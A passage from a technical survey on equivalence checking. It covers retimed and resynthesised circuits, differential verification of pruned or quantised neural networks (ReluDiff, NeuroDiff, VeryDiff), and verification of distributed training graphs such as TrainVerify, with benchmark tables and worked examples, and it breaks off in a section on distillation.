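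If two signals in a group can differ, the checker splits the group. The split weakens the assumption behind every other equality, so the checker tests the remaining groups again. It stops after a round in which no group splits. Each round except the last creates at least one new group, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of signals plus one.

In the example with the enable signal, let g be the AND gate that produces B's output. At the start r, r₁, r₂ and g are all 0, so they form one group. Loading a = 1 and b = 0 separates r₁ from the others, and loading a = 0 and b = 1 separates r₂. The checker now assumes only that r equals g, which is the invariant already proved, so the group {r, g} is stable. The register r therefore matches a gate in B, although it matches none of B's registers.

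Van Eijk tested the method on 26 benchmark circuits, comparing each with a version that other tools had retimed and optimised. The method proved 24 pairs equivalent, while state traversal proved 17 under the same limits of one hour and 100 megabytes for the BDDs. The third column from the right gives the share of the original circuit's signals that had a match in the new one.

| Circuit | Registers before | Registers after | Signals with a match | State traversal | Van Eijk's method |
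|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s208 | 8 | 14 | 55% | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| s420 | 16 | 34 | 55% | 73 s | 5.3 s |
| s838 | 32 | 74 | 55% | not solved | 56 s |
| s510 | 6 | 64 | 42% | 2,683 s | 2.0 s |
| s1238 | 18 | 18 | 30% | 5.5 s | 2.9 s |
| s3271 | 116 | 189 | 26% | not solved | 808 s |
| s5378 | 179 | 263 | 71% | not solved | 801 s |
| s6669 | 239 | 267 | not solved | not solved | not solved |

The advantage is clearest on the first three circuits. State traversal took 256 rounds on s208 and 65,536 on s420, and it didn't finish s838. Van Eijk's method took 8, 32 and 80 rounds on the same circuits. It failed only on s6669 and s3384, because the BDDs grew too large, which is a weakness of the combinational part of the program.

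Van Eijk made the test harder by running an extra optimisation program on the new circuits, which reduced the average share of signals with a match from 85 to 54 percent. The method can therefore tolerate a considerable loss of similarity. The share of matches is also a poor predictor of running time, since s1238 had few matches and took three seconds, while s5378 had many and took 13 minutes.

### When the circuit lacks the signal that the proof needs

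The method is sound, but it can fail to prove that equivalent circuits are equivalent. Suppose both circuits also store an input c in a register k on every tick. A outputs r AND k, and B outputs r₁ AND (r₂ AND k). B no longer contains a gate that computes r₁ AND r₂, so no signal in B matches r.

The checker can still include the equality of the two outputs as a candidate. The circuits can never reach the state r = 1, r₁ = 0, k = 0, but none of the remaining equalities excludes it. Both outputs are 0 in that state. If e = 0 and c = 1, then r and r₁ keep their values while k becomes 1. A now outputs 1 and B outputs 0, so the checker drops the candidate.

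One solution is to add a gate for r₁ AND r₂ to the comparison, purely as an extra signal. Van Eijk's program does this systematically. It works out which gates a forward move of the registers would create, adds them without moving any registers, and searches for matches again. On s3271 it did this four times.

Another solution is to assume the equalities over several consecutive cycles, a technique called k-induction. In the example, this isn't enough by itself, because the circuits could stay in the bad state for any number of cycles. If the checker also requires the states in the sequence to be different, two cycles are enough for the proof. The bad state can follow only itself, which this requirement excludes, or the same state with k = 1, in which the outputs already disagree.

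With that rule and enough cycles, induction can in principle prove any true equality. *Toward Exhaustive Sequential Redundancy Removal* (Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) notes that induction becomes too slow in practice as the number of cycles grows.

### Many changes and no record

Retiming leaves the gates as they are, while resynthesis replaces the logic between registers with different gates that compute the same function. Alternating the two is more powerful than using either alone, because each rewrite creates new places to put registers and each register move changes which logic can be rewritten.

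Jiang and Brayton showed that, apart from its effect on states that a circuit can't return to after start-up, this combination can only merge states that give the same output and lead to the same next state for every input, or split a state into several such states. In circuit B without the enable signal, the states 00, 01 and 10 all give output 0, and the state that follows each of them depends only on the next inputs. Moving the registers forward merges all three into r = 0.

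If the enable signal is built from ordinary gates, those three states no longer lead to the same next state, because each keeps its own value when e = 0. Retiming and resynthesis then can't turn B into A, even though the two circuits still behave identically, so these steps don't connect every pair of functionally equivalent circuits.

Jiang and Brayton's PSPACE-completeness theorem, mentioned in the first section, is strictly about deciding whether unrecorded retiming and resynthesis steps connect two machines. The proof starts with a known PSPACE-complete problem. A compact formula f maps each number from 1 to n to a number in that range, and the question is whether repeatedly applying f to 1 ever gives n. With 100-bit numbers, the sequence could have about 10³⁰ steps, but following it takes very little memory.

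They turn this question into two machines with no inputs. Both machines follow f, except at state n and at an extra state 0, which always leads to 1. In the first machine, n leads to 1, and in the second, n leads to 0. Suppose n = 4 and f sends 1 to 3 and 3 to 4. The first machine repeats the cycle 1, 3, 4, while the second repeats 1, 3, 4, 0. Merging and splitting can't make these cycles the same length, so the machines are not connected.

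If f instead sends 3 back to 1, both machines alternate between 1 and 3 and never reach 4. The states outside the cycle can all merge into it, which makes the machines identical. Retiming and resynthesis can therefore turn one machine into the other exactly when f never leads from 1 to n. A fast method for detecting when this is possible would also solve the original problem.

Every state in this construction gives the same output, so the two machines are functionally equivalent in both cases. The theorem is about detecting the connection, so a checker might still prove equivalence some other way. But proving sequential equivalence in general is also PSPACE-complete, so knowing which kinds of steps a tool used doesn't guarantee an easier problem.

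Zhou (2009), in *Retiming and Resynthesis with Sweep Are Complete for Sequential Transformations*, disputes whether the theorem applies to real circuits. Jiang and Brayton let a variable take any finite number of values, whereas real registers hold bits. Five states need three bits, which have eight combinations, and Zhou argues that merging and splitting can't produce the three extra states. According to Zhou, the complexity of detecting retiming and resynthesis in real circuits is still open, but determining whether two circuits differ only in the binary codes for their states is PSPACE-hard.

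Jiang and Brayton's conservative advice to check equivalence after each step doesn't depend on this dispute. Recording every step instead makes the problem no harder than combinational equivalence checking. The checker compares the arrangement of gates to verify each retiming step, and runs a combinational check to verify each resynthesis step.

Long sequences of changes also complicate start-up. If a tool only moves registers, the circuit needs at most one extra start-up cycle per register. At one gigahertz, a million registers would add at most about a thousandth of a second. If the tool alternates retiming with resynthesis, the number of extra cycles has no fixed limit.

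### Short sequences of changes

The theorem allows any number of steps. In *Inductive Equivalence Checking under Retiming and Resynthesis*, Jiang and Hung asked how far a checker can get without a record if the sequence is short. They first proved a claim that van Eijk had stated without proof, that his method with added gates always succeeds if the tool has only moved registers. For that proof, the checker only needs to match enough signals to cut every loop in each circuit, because it can calculate the rest from these and the inputs.

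If a tool moves the registers (retiming) and then rewrites the logic (resynthesis), every gate in the new circuit may be different. But resynthesis doesn't change what the registers store, so each register can still match a signal in the original. If the tool then moves the registers again, some of them may match an original signal from one cycle earlier or later. Jiang and Hung therefore compare signals across neighbouring cycles as well as within the same cycle, and proved that this finds enough matches for retiming followed by resynthesis and another retiming.

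The method can fail if the tool rewrites the logic, moves the registers and rewrites the logic again. The first rewrite can replace the original gates, the register moves can replace the stored signals, and the second rewrite can replace the gates that the first one produced. The original and final circuits may then have no matching signals.

Jiang and Hung tested their checker on 27 benchmark circuits, with a SAT solver instead of BDDs and a time limit of about 17 hours per circuit. It verified 25 after retiming alone and the same 25 after retiming and resynthesis. The largest had 14,169 gates and 1,426 registers before the changes. With a second round of retiming, the largest circuit it verified had about 2,200 gates and 211 registers.

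| Circuit | Retiming | Retiming and resynthesis | Retiming, resynthesis and retiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| s953 | 0.9 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s |
| s1423 | 2.2 s | 5.4 s | 19 s |
| s838.1 | 15 s | 56 s | 180 s |
| s1512 | 5.6 s | 33 s | 262 s |

For most circuits, the checker didn't have to look more than one cycle ahead. The number of rounds mattered more, and on s838.1 it rose from 43 to 82 and then 154 as the tool made more changes, because false matches became harder to eliminate.

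### Recording the changes or restricting them

Without a record, a commercial checker can try to undo the retiming. In 2005 Formality moved the registers in both designs as far as possible towards the inputs or outputs, where it could match them again. Netolická, who worked on this part of the program, reviewed the alternatives and concluded that this method was the best compromise between speed and range.

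Moving the registers to the edges had serious drawbacks. The checker had to compare everything between them as one large block of logic, with no registers in the middle to divide the work. Moving registers backward often required copying gates, which made the circuit even larger. Registers inside loops couldn't reach the edges. One extra test output could also send the same register to different places in the two designs.

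Netolická considered moving registers only forward, so that each would stop at the same gate in both designs. This works if the gates are the same, but it can fail after resynthesis. For example, a tool can simplify (a AND b) OR b to b, which removes a gate where a register would have stopped. The register then moves further in the optimised design than in the original, so the checker can't match the two.

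A synthesis tool can avoid much of this by passing information to the checker. *Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*, by Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues, describes such a system from Synopsys and the Swiss university EPFL. The synthesis tool uses the same kind of induction as van Eijk to look for signals that are equal in every reachable state, and merges them. It also records guides for the checker, including the initial values it assumed for the registers.

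The checker uses combinational methods for most of the design, and the slower sequential methods only in regions where the synthesis tool made sequential changes. Testa and colleagues tried the system on ten commercial designs, and the checker verified them all. The chips were 2.0 percent smaller on average and 3.6 percent smaller at most, and they used 1.9 percent less power on average and 5.4 percent less at most. These savings depend on verification, because design teams usually avoid optimisations that they can't check.

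A full synthesis history can be even more useful. Jiang and Hung describe a proposal by Robert Brayton and Alan Mishchenko to keep every intermediate version of the circuit in one database that merges repeated gates. The checker could read the invariants from the database instead of guessing and refining them. This only works if the synthesis tool kept its history and the checker has access to it.

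Circuits can also be designed to be easier to verify. Liveris, Zhou and Banerjee (2009) use a property called Complete-k-Distinguishability, which means that k cycles of inputs are enough to tell any two states apart by their outputs. One cycle is enough for circuit A, because r = 0 and r = 1 give different outputs. In circuit B, the states 00, 01 and 10 all give the same output, and without an enable signal no later input can distinguish them.

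If both circuits have the property, the checker can identify corresponding states from their outputs. Liveris and colleagues proved that their method works after any number of retiming and resynthesis steps. They also found a way to enforce the property without limiting what those steps can do, and their experiments showed that enforcing it can speed up verification.

### Large designs and unrolled circuits

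Dureja and colleagues describe how IBM's checker applies the same kind of search to very large designs. The checker can use matching names to narrow the candidates, and it makes a separate miter for each suspected equality. A large design can require millions of miters, partly because the checker has to compare signals again whenever it splits a group.

To make the miters smaller, the checker provisionally replaces each signal with its suspected equal before proving that they match. A wrong guess can change the logic that depends on it, so the checker can't rely on a proof until it has also proved the guesses that proof depends on. Case, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *Optimal Redundancy Removal without Fixedpoint Computation* that older programs therefore often had no confirmed equalities until the entire search had settled. IBM's newer program records which proofs depend on which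 guesses, so it can merge some signals much earlier.

If induction can't prove an equality, the checker tries stronger but slower methods. Giving up on even one true equality can be a serious problem, because many others may depend on it. Dureja and colleagues made equivalence checking 2.1 times faster by scheduling these methods better and making other changes. Their program could search exhaustively for equal signals in designs with up to 857,110 AND gates and 75,952 registers.

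Bounded model checking needs no invariants because it checks only a fixed number of cycles. The program unrolls the circuit by making one copy of the logic for each cycle and connecting each copy to the next where the registers used to be. In the first example, r and the output of circuit B in cycle 5 both become the AND of a and b from cycle 4, so structural hashing merges the two gates immediately. A match between registers that is hard to see after retiming can therefore be obvious after unrolling.

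Yu, Che and Zhang (2025) use this in *FRAIG-BMC* by combining sweeping with bounded checking, as mentioned earlier. They tested 17 designs against retimed versions, allowing an hour for each. The table compares their program with ABC's bounded model checker.

| Design | Cycles checked by ABC | Cycles checked by FRAIG-BMC |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 5 | 39 |
| SHA-256 hashing | 5 | 36 |
| I2C bus controller | 20 | 243 |
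| USB interface | 42 | 480 |
| Triple DES encryption | 1,300 | 1,039 |
| Discrete Fourier transform | 8 | 3 |

FRAIG-BMC checked more cycles than ABC in 14 of the 17 designs and fewer in three. ABC had already removed duplicate logic from every design beforehand, so the additional matches appeared only after unrolling. In the Fourier transform, FRAIG-BMC merged more than 80,000 functionally equal nodes but checked fewer cycles than ABC, so finding many matches doesn't always save time. These results don't prove equivalence, because a difference could still appear in a later cycle.

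### How much a record adds to similarity

After a short sequence of changes, a circuit is often still similar enough to the original for a checker to prove them equivalent. The checkers by van Eijk and by Jiang and Hung had no synthesis record, yet they verified most of their test circuits by finding matching signals. The matches have to be in the right places, which may be why van Eijk's checker could verify s3271 with matches for only 26 percent of its signals. As the worked examples show, one missing gate can prevent a proof even when the circuits are otherwise very similar.

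A record of the intermediate versions becomes more useful as the changes accumulate. After two rounds of resynthesis with retiming in between, the first and last circuits may share no signals, but each recorded version still closely resembles the next. This similarity makes it easier for the checker to prove each neighbouring pair equivalent, and it can then combine the proofs.

In industrial use, the two are harder to separate. Testa and colleagues' checker had guides from the synthesis tool, but it also used sequential proofs in the regions that had changed, so its ten successes don't show how much the guides contributed. IBM's program shows that a checker can find equalities in very large designs mainly through simulation and proof. Matching names can also help, and those names record a little about where each signal came from.

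## A neural network and its compressed or rewritten copy

Engineers often compress a trained neural network so that it runs faster or fits on a smaller device. The copy usually keeps the original's layers and has similar weights, so the pair resembles a circuit and its optimised version. A verifier can use this similarity by pairing each neuron with its counterpart. But compression changes the outputs slightly, so the verifier has to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs instead of proving them equal. Exact proofs are possible when engineers only reorganise a model's calculations, for example to spread them over thousands of processors.

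### Two kinds of equivalence

In a feed-forward network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and then applies an activation function. The usual choice in this research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is active when its sum is positive. As long as the set of active neurons stays the same, the output is a linear function of the input. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active neurons, and a verifier may have to consider many of them.

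Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 16 instead of 32. Pruning removes connections or whole neurons, which has the same effect as setting their weights to 0. Engineers often retrain a pruned network to recover lost accuracy, which also changes the remaining weights. They then usually test the compressed network on sample data, but these tests can't show how it behaves on every input.

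Verifiers mostly use one of two definitions of equivalence, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies both. Two networks are equivalent within a tolerance ε if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a chosen region. They are top-class equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same class.

Neither definition implies the other. Suppose the original network scores a picture 5.00 for "cat" and 4.98 for "dog", and the copy scores it 4.99 and 5.01. The scores agree within 0.05, but the top class has changed. Conversely, doubling every score never changes the top class but can change the scores by much more than 0.05.

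Proving that two ReLU networks are equivalent within a tolerance was already known to be coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-class equivalence. In the worst case, comparing two networks is therefore as hard as comparing two combinational circuits.

Tolerances also add up. If each of ten compression steps changes the output by less than 0.01, the first and last networks can differ by almost 0.1. Circuit designers can chain any number of equivalence proofs without accumulating error.

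### Bounding the difference neuron by neuron

Differential verification compares two networks by tracking the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons, layer by layer. The simplest method, which is to compute the range of each network's output separately and subtract, ignores that both networks receive the same input.

Let x be the values entering a layer of the original network, x′ the corresponding values in the copy, and δ = x′ − x. If the layers' weights are W and W′, their weighted sums differ by

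W′x′ − Wx = W′δ + (W′ − W)x

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by this layer's weights. If the biases also differ, the verifier adds that difference.

The next step is the ReLU, which never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. Therefore, if two sums differ by δ before the ReLU, their difference afterward lies between min(0, δ) and max(0, δ).

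Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input x between −1 and 1, with weight 1 in the original and 0.99 in the copy. The original's output lies in [0, 1] and the copy's in [0, 0.99]. Subtracting the original's range from the copy's gives a difference anywhere in [−1, 0.99]. With paired bounds, the sums before the ReLU differ by −0.01x, which lies in [−0.01, 0.01], and the ReLU can't widen that range.

Suppose this neuron feeds an output with weight 2 in the original and 2.02 in the copy. The formula gives 2.02 × [−0.01, 0.01] + 0.02 × [0, 1], or [−0.0202, 0.0402].

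| Method | Difference after the first neuron | Difference at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | [−1, 0.99] | [−2, 1.9998] |
| Paired bounds | [−0.01, 0.01] | [−0.0202, 0.0402] |
| Paired bounds, with the input split at 0 | [−0.01, 0] | [−0.0002, 0] |
| True difference | [−0.01, 0] | [−0.0002, 0] |

The paired bound is about 66 times narrower than the separate one, but still about 300 times wider than the true range. The two weight changes almost cancel, but the bound doesn't reflect this because the verifier treats the two terms as unrelated intervals. Splitting the input region at 0 solves the problem. Both neurons output 0 for negative inputs and are active for positive ones, where the verifier can keep the difference as a formula, −0.0202x + 0.02x = −0.0002x.

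The paired neurons play a similar role to cut points in circuits, but their values don't have to be equal. The verifier doesn't have to search for the pairs, because compression leaves each neuron in its place. But the pairing has to be right. If someone swapped two neurons in the copy along with all their weights, the copy would compute the same function, but the paired weights could differ so much that the bounds became useless.

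### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced this method in *ReluDiff*. They first compared a network with an exact copy of itself. Every difference in the formula is then 0, so ReluDiff finished the proof in one pass and in less than a second. They also joined the two copies into one larger network and gave the same problem to two leading verifiers for single networks. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly couldn't complete the proof however long it ran. Kissat had similar trouble with identical circuits when it didn't search for matches.

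If the first bounds are too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region in two and tries each half. It does this by dividing the range of the input with the most influence on the difference between the two networks' outputs. This may not be the input ReluVal would split, which is the one with the most influence on a single network's output.

The main experiment used 49 networks, each paired with a copy whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32. Of these, 45 advise pilots on avoiding collisions, three recognise handwritten digits, and one uses a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking. Paulsen and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per problem.

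| Networks | Hidden neurons | Inputs that may vary | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 each | ranges from earlier studies | 123 of 142 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, small | 300 | every pixel, by up to 3 grey levels | 100 of 100 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, medium | 1,024 | every pixel, by up to 3 grey levels | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, large | 4,096 | every pixel, by up to 3 grey levels | 22 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
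| Digits, large | 4,096 | three pixels, to any value | 100 of 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Activities | 500 | every input, by up to 0.1 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |

ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 problems, including those on the small and medium digit networks under three-pixel changes, and neither of the other programs proved more than 413. On the small digit network with every pixel varying, ReluDiff took 29 seconds for all 100 problems, while ReluVal took more than 26 hours. In one group of collision-avoidance problems, ReluVal had to split the input region into more than 66 million pieces and ReluDiff into about 66,000.

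The tolerances were fairly loose. For collision avoidance, the tolerance was 0.05 on scores that range from −0.5 to 0.5. For the digits, it was 1 on scores that typically range from −10 to 10.

ReluDiff's published rules were also slightly weaker than the general ReLU rule. In the example above, ReluDiff would have used 0.99 as the upper bound after the first neuron, because the team hadn't yet proved the tighter limit when it submitted the paper.

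*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) improves on ReluDiff's bounds. When a ReLU might be on or off, ReluDiff often replaces a formula for the difference with two fixed numbers, while NeuroDiff uses sloping bounds that keep some of the formula. NeuroDiff also represents some of the differences with their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers.

One example compares a small network with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Analyzing the two networks separately bounds the difference between their outputs by [−21.83, 21.12], while ReluDiff bounds it by [−3.11, 2.56]. Using sloping bounds narrows the interval to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding a symbolic variable narrows it to [−1.65, 1.18].

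Sloping bounds and symbols work much better together than apart. On the large digit network with changes of up to 8 grey levels, one pass of an improved version of ReluDiff gave an average guaranteed limit of 3.80 on the difference. Sloping bounds alone reduced this limit to 2.39 and symbols alone to 3.77, but together they reduced it to 1.30.

This made stricter proofs possible. With the collision-avoidance tolerance cut to 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 53 more of the 142 problems than the improved ReluDiff. On the large digit network, with 24 pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 problems, while the improved ReluDiff proved one. NeuroDiff was up to a thousand times faster, though slightly slower on some easy problems.

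Its largest network still had only about four million weights. Both programs also require the two networks to have the same arrangement of neurons, apart from any that pruning has removed.

### Differences that share their sources of error

Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a program that represents ranges as zonotopes. In a zonotope, each value is a fixed number plus multiples of several unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If two values depend on the same unknown, the terms containing it can cancel when the program subtracts one value from the other.

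VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them, which starts at 0 and passes through the layers along with the other two. A ReLU has nine cases, because each of the two paired neurons can be always on, always off or undecided. Six have a simple rule. For example, the difference stays the same if both neurons are always on and becomes 0 if both are always off. In the other three, VeryDiff adds a new unknown to cover the error.

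In the earlier example, VeryDiff's rule represents the difference after the first neuron as −0.005x + 0.005e, where e is a new unknown. This has the same range as before, [−0.01, 0.01], but still depends partly on x. The x term nearly cancels at the output, which leaves a bound of [−0.0102, 0.0202], about half as wide as the interval bound.

VeryDiff's tests used pruned networks, some of them retrained. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The last row uses a definition of equivalence based on confidence, explained below. Its networks classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where small networks are attractive because physicists need very fast decisions.

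| Test | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up where both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, within a tolerance | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
| Digits, within a tolerance | 352 | 175 | 517 times |
| Particle jets, by confidence | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

Teuber and colleagues warn that the speed-up in the digit tests may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80 percent of its time there refining bounds. α,β-CROWN was also better at finding inputs on which the networks differed. It found 110 in the digit tests, while VeryDiff found 62.

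A better test of the role of similarity is to switch off the third zonotope and leave the rest of VeryDiff unchanged. On one set of digit networks, the program proved about 15 times as many tolerance problems with the third zonotope on as with it off. The networks were the same in both runs, so the gain came from tracking their differences. Larger weight differences and errors that build up over many ReLUs can reduce the speed-up.

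### Why close scores do not settle the top class

Tracking the difference did not help VeryDiff prove top-class equivalence and slowed it down. Teuber and colleagues argue that any form of differential verification would have the same problem.

Let m be the original network's score for class A minus its score for class B, and let m′ be the same difference for the copy. Top-class equivalence requires m′ to be at least 0 whenever m is. Suppose the verifier has proved that m and m′ differ by at most 0.1. If m is at least 0, this guarantees only that m′ is at least −0.1, so the copy might still score B above A. A smaller nonzero bound has the same problem, because m can be arbitrarily close to 0.

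The verifier can still use the separate bounds on the copy's scores, but those don't reflect the similarity between the networks. The property is also usually false over large regions, since pruning nearly always moves the boundary between classes a little. A proof therefore has to leave out inputs near the boundary.

Teuber and colleagues do this by requiring the same top class only where the original network is confident. Most classifiers turn their scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the top class has confidence c, the other classes share the remaining 1 − c, so its score must exceed every other score by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). At 90 percent confidence, the difference is at least about 2.2.

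If compression changes no lead by more than 2.2, the copy can't rank another class above the original's choice on any input where the original is at least 90 percent confident. The leads stay within that limit if each score changes by less than 1.1. VeryDiff checks this for each pair of classes with linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear formula under linear constraints.

This let VeryDiff cover much larger input regions than a small box around one example. On the particle-jet networks, with a threshold of 99 percent, VeryDiff ran up to 677 times faster when it tracked differences than when it did not. However, a very high threshold can make the guarantee almost empty. On three networks, both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN succeeded only for inputs on which the original network was at least 99.99999 percent confident.

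The definition also relies on the original network's confidence being meaningful. Teuber and colleagues consider this reasonable when checking a copy, since the engineers already trust the original. But if the original is wrong with high confidence, the copy can be too.

### Newer uses of paired neurons

Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of change. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks in which a polynomial replaces the activation function so that they can run on encrypted data. The verifier's bounds include the largest gap between the polynomial and the original function. *SimCert* (2026) uses layer-by-layer differences for compressed networks, but aims for probabilistic guarantees.

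Other programs compare two runs of one network, with identical weights but slightly different inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's zonotopes to this problem. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adds a node for the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. If both inputs to a pair of ReLUs are negative, their outputs are equal, however far apart the inputs are.

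*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a layer of a network with a replacement built to be easier to understand. The replacement has far more hidden neurons than inputs, so verification takes a lot of computation. The verifier bounds the difference between the original and the replacement one layer at a time.

### One model spread over thousands of processors

Developers train large language models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). They may give different GPUs different training examples, different parts of a matrix or different layers of the model. Dividing the work should not change the calculation, but mistakes are common. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) found between 25 and 28 such bugs in the records of each of three training systems. Some cause no crash, and the model trains incorrectly for weeks.

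Suppose a model computes y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. One GPU can compute x₁w₁ and another x₂w₂. A communication step called all-reduce then adds the two results and gives the sum to both GPUs. If a bug leaves that step out, the first GPU uses x₁w₁ instead of y. That value may look plausible, but it is wrong whenever x₂w₂ isn't 0.

TrainVerify compares two graphs of a whole training step, including the updates to the weights. One graph is written as if for a single processor, and the other divides the calculation among many. The program treats data and weights as symbols, so a proof applies to all their possible values.

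To match the graphs, it uses lineage, a record of how the pieces of each tensor (an array of numbers) fit together. In the example, the lineage shows that y is the sum of r₁ and r₂ before the all-reduce, and that both GPUs hold all of y afterwards. The training system nnScaler normally discards this record after dividing the work, so Lu and colleagues changed nnScaler to keep it.

TrainVerify uses the matched tensors as cut points to split the graphs into stages, then proves each stage separately, assuming that its inputs match. It can check later stages before earlier ones are finished, but accepts the whole proof only if every stage succeeds. A wrong entry for a tensor inside the model can't produce a false proof, because an earlier stage must prove each relation that a later stage assumes.

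The tensors are still too large to handle number by number, so TrainVerify shrinks them. In a matrix multiplication, every entry of the result follows the same formula, applied to a different row and column. The position of each number the formula uses is a linear function of the entry's position, plus a constant. Two points along each dimension are enough to determine such a function. Lu and colleagues proved that if two calculations of this kind agree on suitable small tensors, with at least two positions along each relevant dimension, they also agree on the full-sized ones. Operations without this regular pattern, such as looking up a word in a table, need separate treatment.

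Each check ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory.

| Model | Weights | GPUs in the training plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

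Verification time hardly depended on the size of the tensors and grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. TrainVerify detected all 14 bugs that the team recreated from real systems, each in under a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler. In one, nnScaler divided a text among GPUs without dividing the matching list of word positions, so each GPU treated its piece as the start of the text.

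The largest of these models has more than 100,000 times as many weights as NeuroDiff's largest network, but the two verification problems differ. In an exact rewrite, matching operations receive equal inputs, so the checker can usually compare formulas without determining which neurons are active. After compression, the inputs differ slightly, and the verifier must determine how each layer changes that difference.

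### Rewriting one calculation into the other

Other checkers use algebraic rules, such as A × B + A × C = A × (B + C). Applying rules in the wrong order can make a later rule unusable, so these programs use equality saturation, which keeps the old form alongside the new one in a shared graph. They keep applying rules until nothing new appears or they reach a limit. If both calculations end up in the same group of equal expressions, they are equivalent. *BoolE* uses a similar method to recover the adders in optimised multipliers.

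*Verifying Semantic Equivalence of Large Models with Equality Saturation* presents Aerify, an early program of this kind. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports that a later program, Scalify, verified the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 within minutes on an ordinary machine and found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's systems. Scalify reuses its work on repeated layers, which probably accounts for much of its speed. TrainVerify checks every layer because developers may divide each one differently.

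A distributed model's outputs may be spread over several GPUs, so they don't always have the same form as the original model's. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two to Entangle*, therefore check whether the original outputs can be reconstructed from the distributed ones. Their program does this for GPT and Llama 3 models by repeated rewriting.

A checker with a fixed list of rules can fail to prove a true equivalence if a necessary rule is missing. This is more likely when two teams have written the same model in different software frameworks. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a checker for that case that discovers new rules as it runs.

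### Real numbers, rounded numbers and whole numbers

TrainVerify's proofs are about exact real numbers, but GPUs round after nearly every operation. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Dividing a sum among GPUs changes the order of addition, so a correct distributed model can give slightly different results from the original. TrainVerify accepts such a model because its formula and the original's are equal in ordinary algebra.

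Comparing formulas is useful for finding bugs. Tests that compare numerical results can't easily tell a small bug from rounding noise, whereas a missing all-reduce changes the formula. But a proof that the formulas are equal doesn't bound the rounding error, which could still affect training.

Developers sometimes change the calculation on purpose, for example by averaging over the data on one GPU instead of all of them. The user can tell TrainVerify to substitute the exact operation before checking, but then the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

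It also does not cover kernels, the programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, by Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, addresses part of this gap with a checker for optimised kernels, including some written by language models.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding, so a checker can compare two designs bit by bit. *EquivFusion*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, does this by turning PyTorch or C++ programs and hardware designs into a common form, building a miter and passing it to a solver. In one test, the solver proved that a C++ program and a hardware design were equivalent, although they sort eight 8-bit numbers by different algorithms. Both begin by ordering the first two numbers, but they then make their comparisons in different orders.

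They also compared a PyTorch calculation with a circuit of logic gates. Each multiplied two pairs of 8-bit numbers and added the products. The PyTorch version kept only the lowest 8 bits of each product, while the circuit kept all 16 and dropped the extra bits at the end. The two were equivalent with 8-bit outputs, because the higher bits never affect the lowest eight. When the team extended the outputs to 32 bits, the solver found an input that gave different results. They traced the mismatch to how the circuit extended negative numbers to more bits.

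## A student model and its teacher

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a smaller model that needs less compute. Pruning and quantisation leave each neuron in its place, but a distilled student may have fewer layers or a different architecture. A verifier then has no existing list of which neurons to pair, so it can't start from the paired bounds of the previous section.

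### What the distillation loss measures

A model's scores for the possible answers are called logits. In distillation, developers usually divide the logits z by a temperature T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph and gives "cat" a logit of 4, "dog" 2 and "car" 0.

| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
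|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Car | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature makes the unlikely answers count for more, so the student also learns that a dog is a more reasonable mistake than a car. Training then minimises

L = E over x from D of [ Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher, x) × log( pᵢ(teacher, x) / pᵢ(student, x) ) ]

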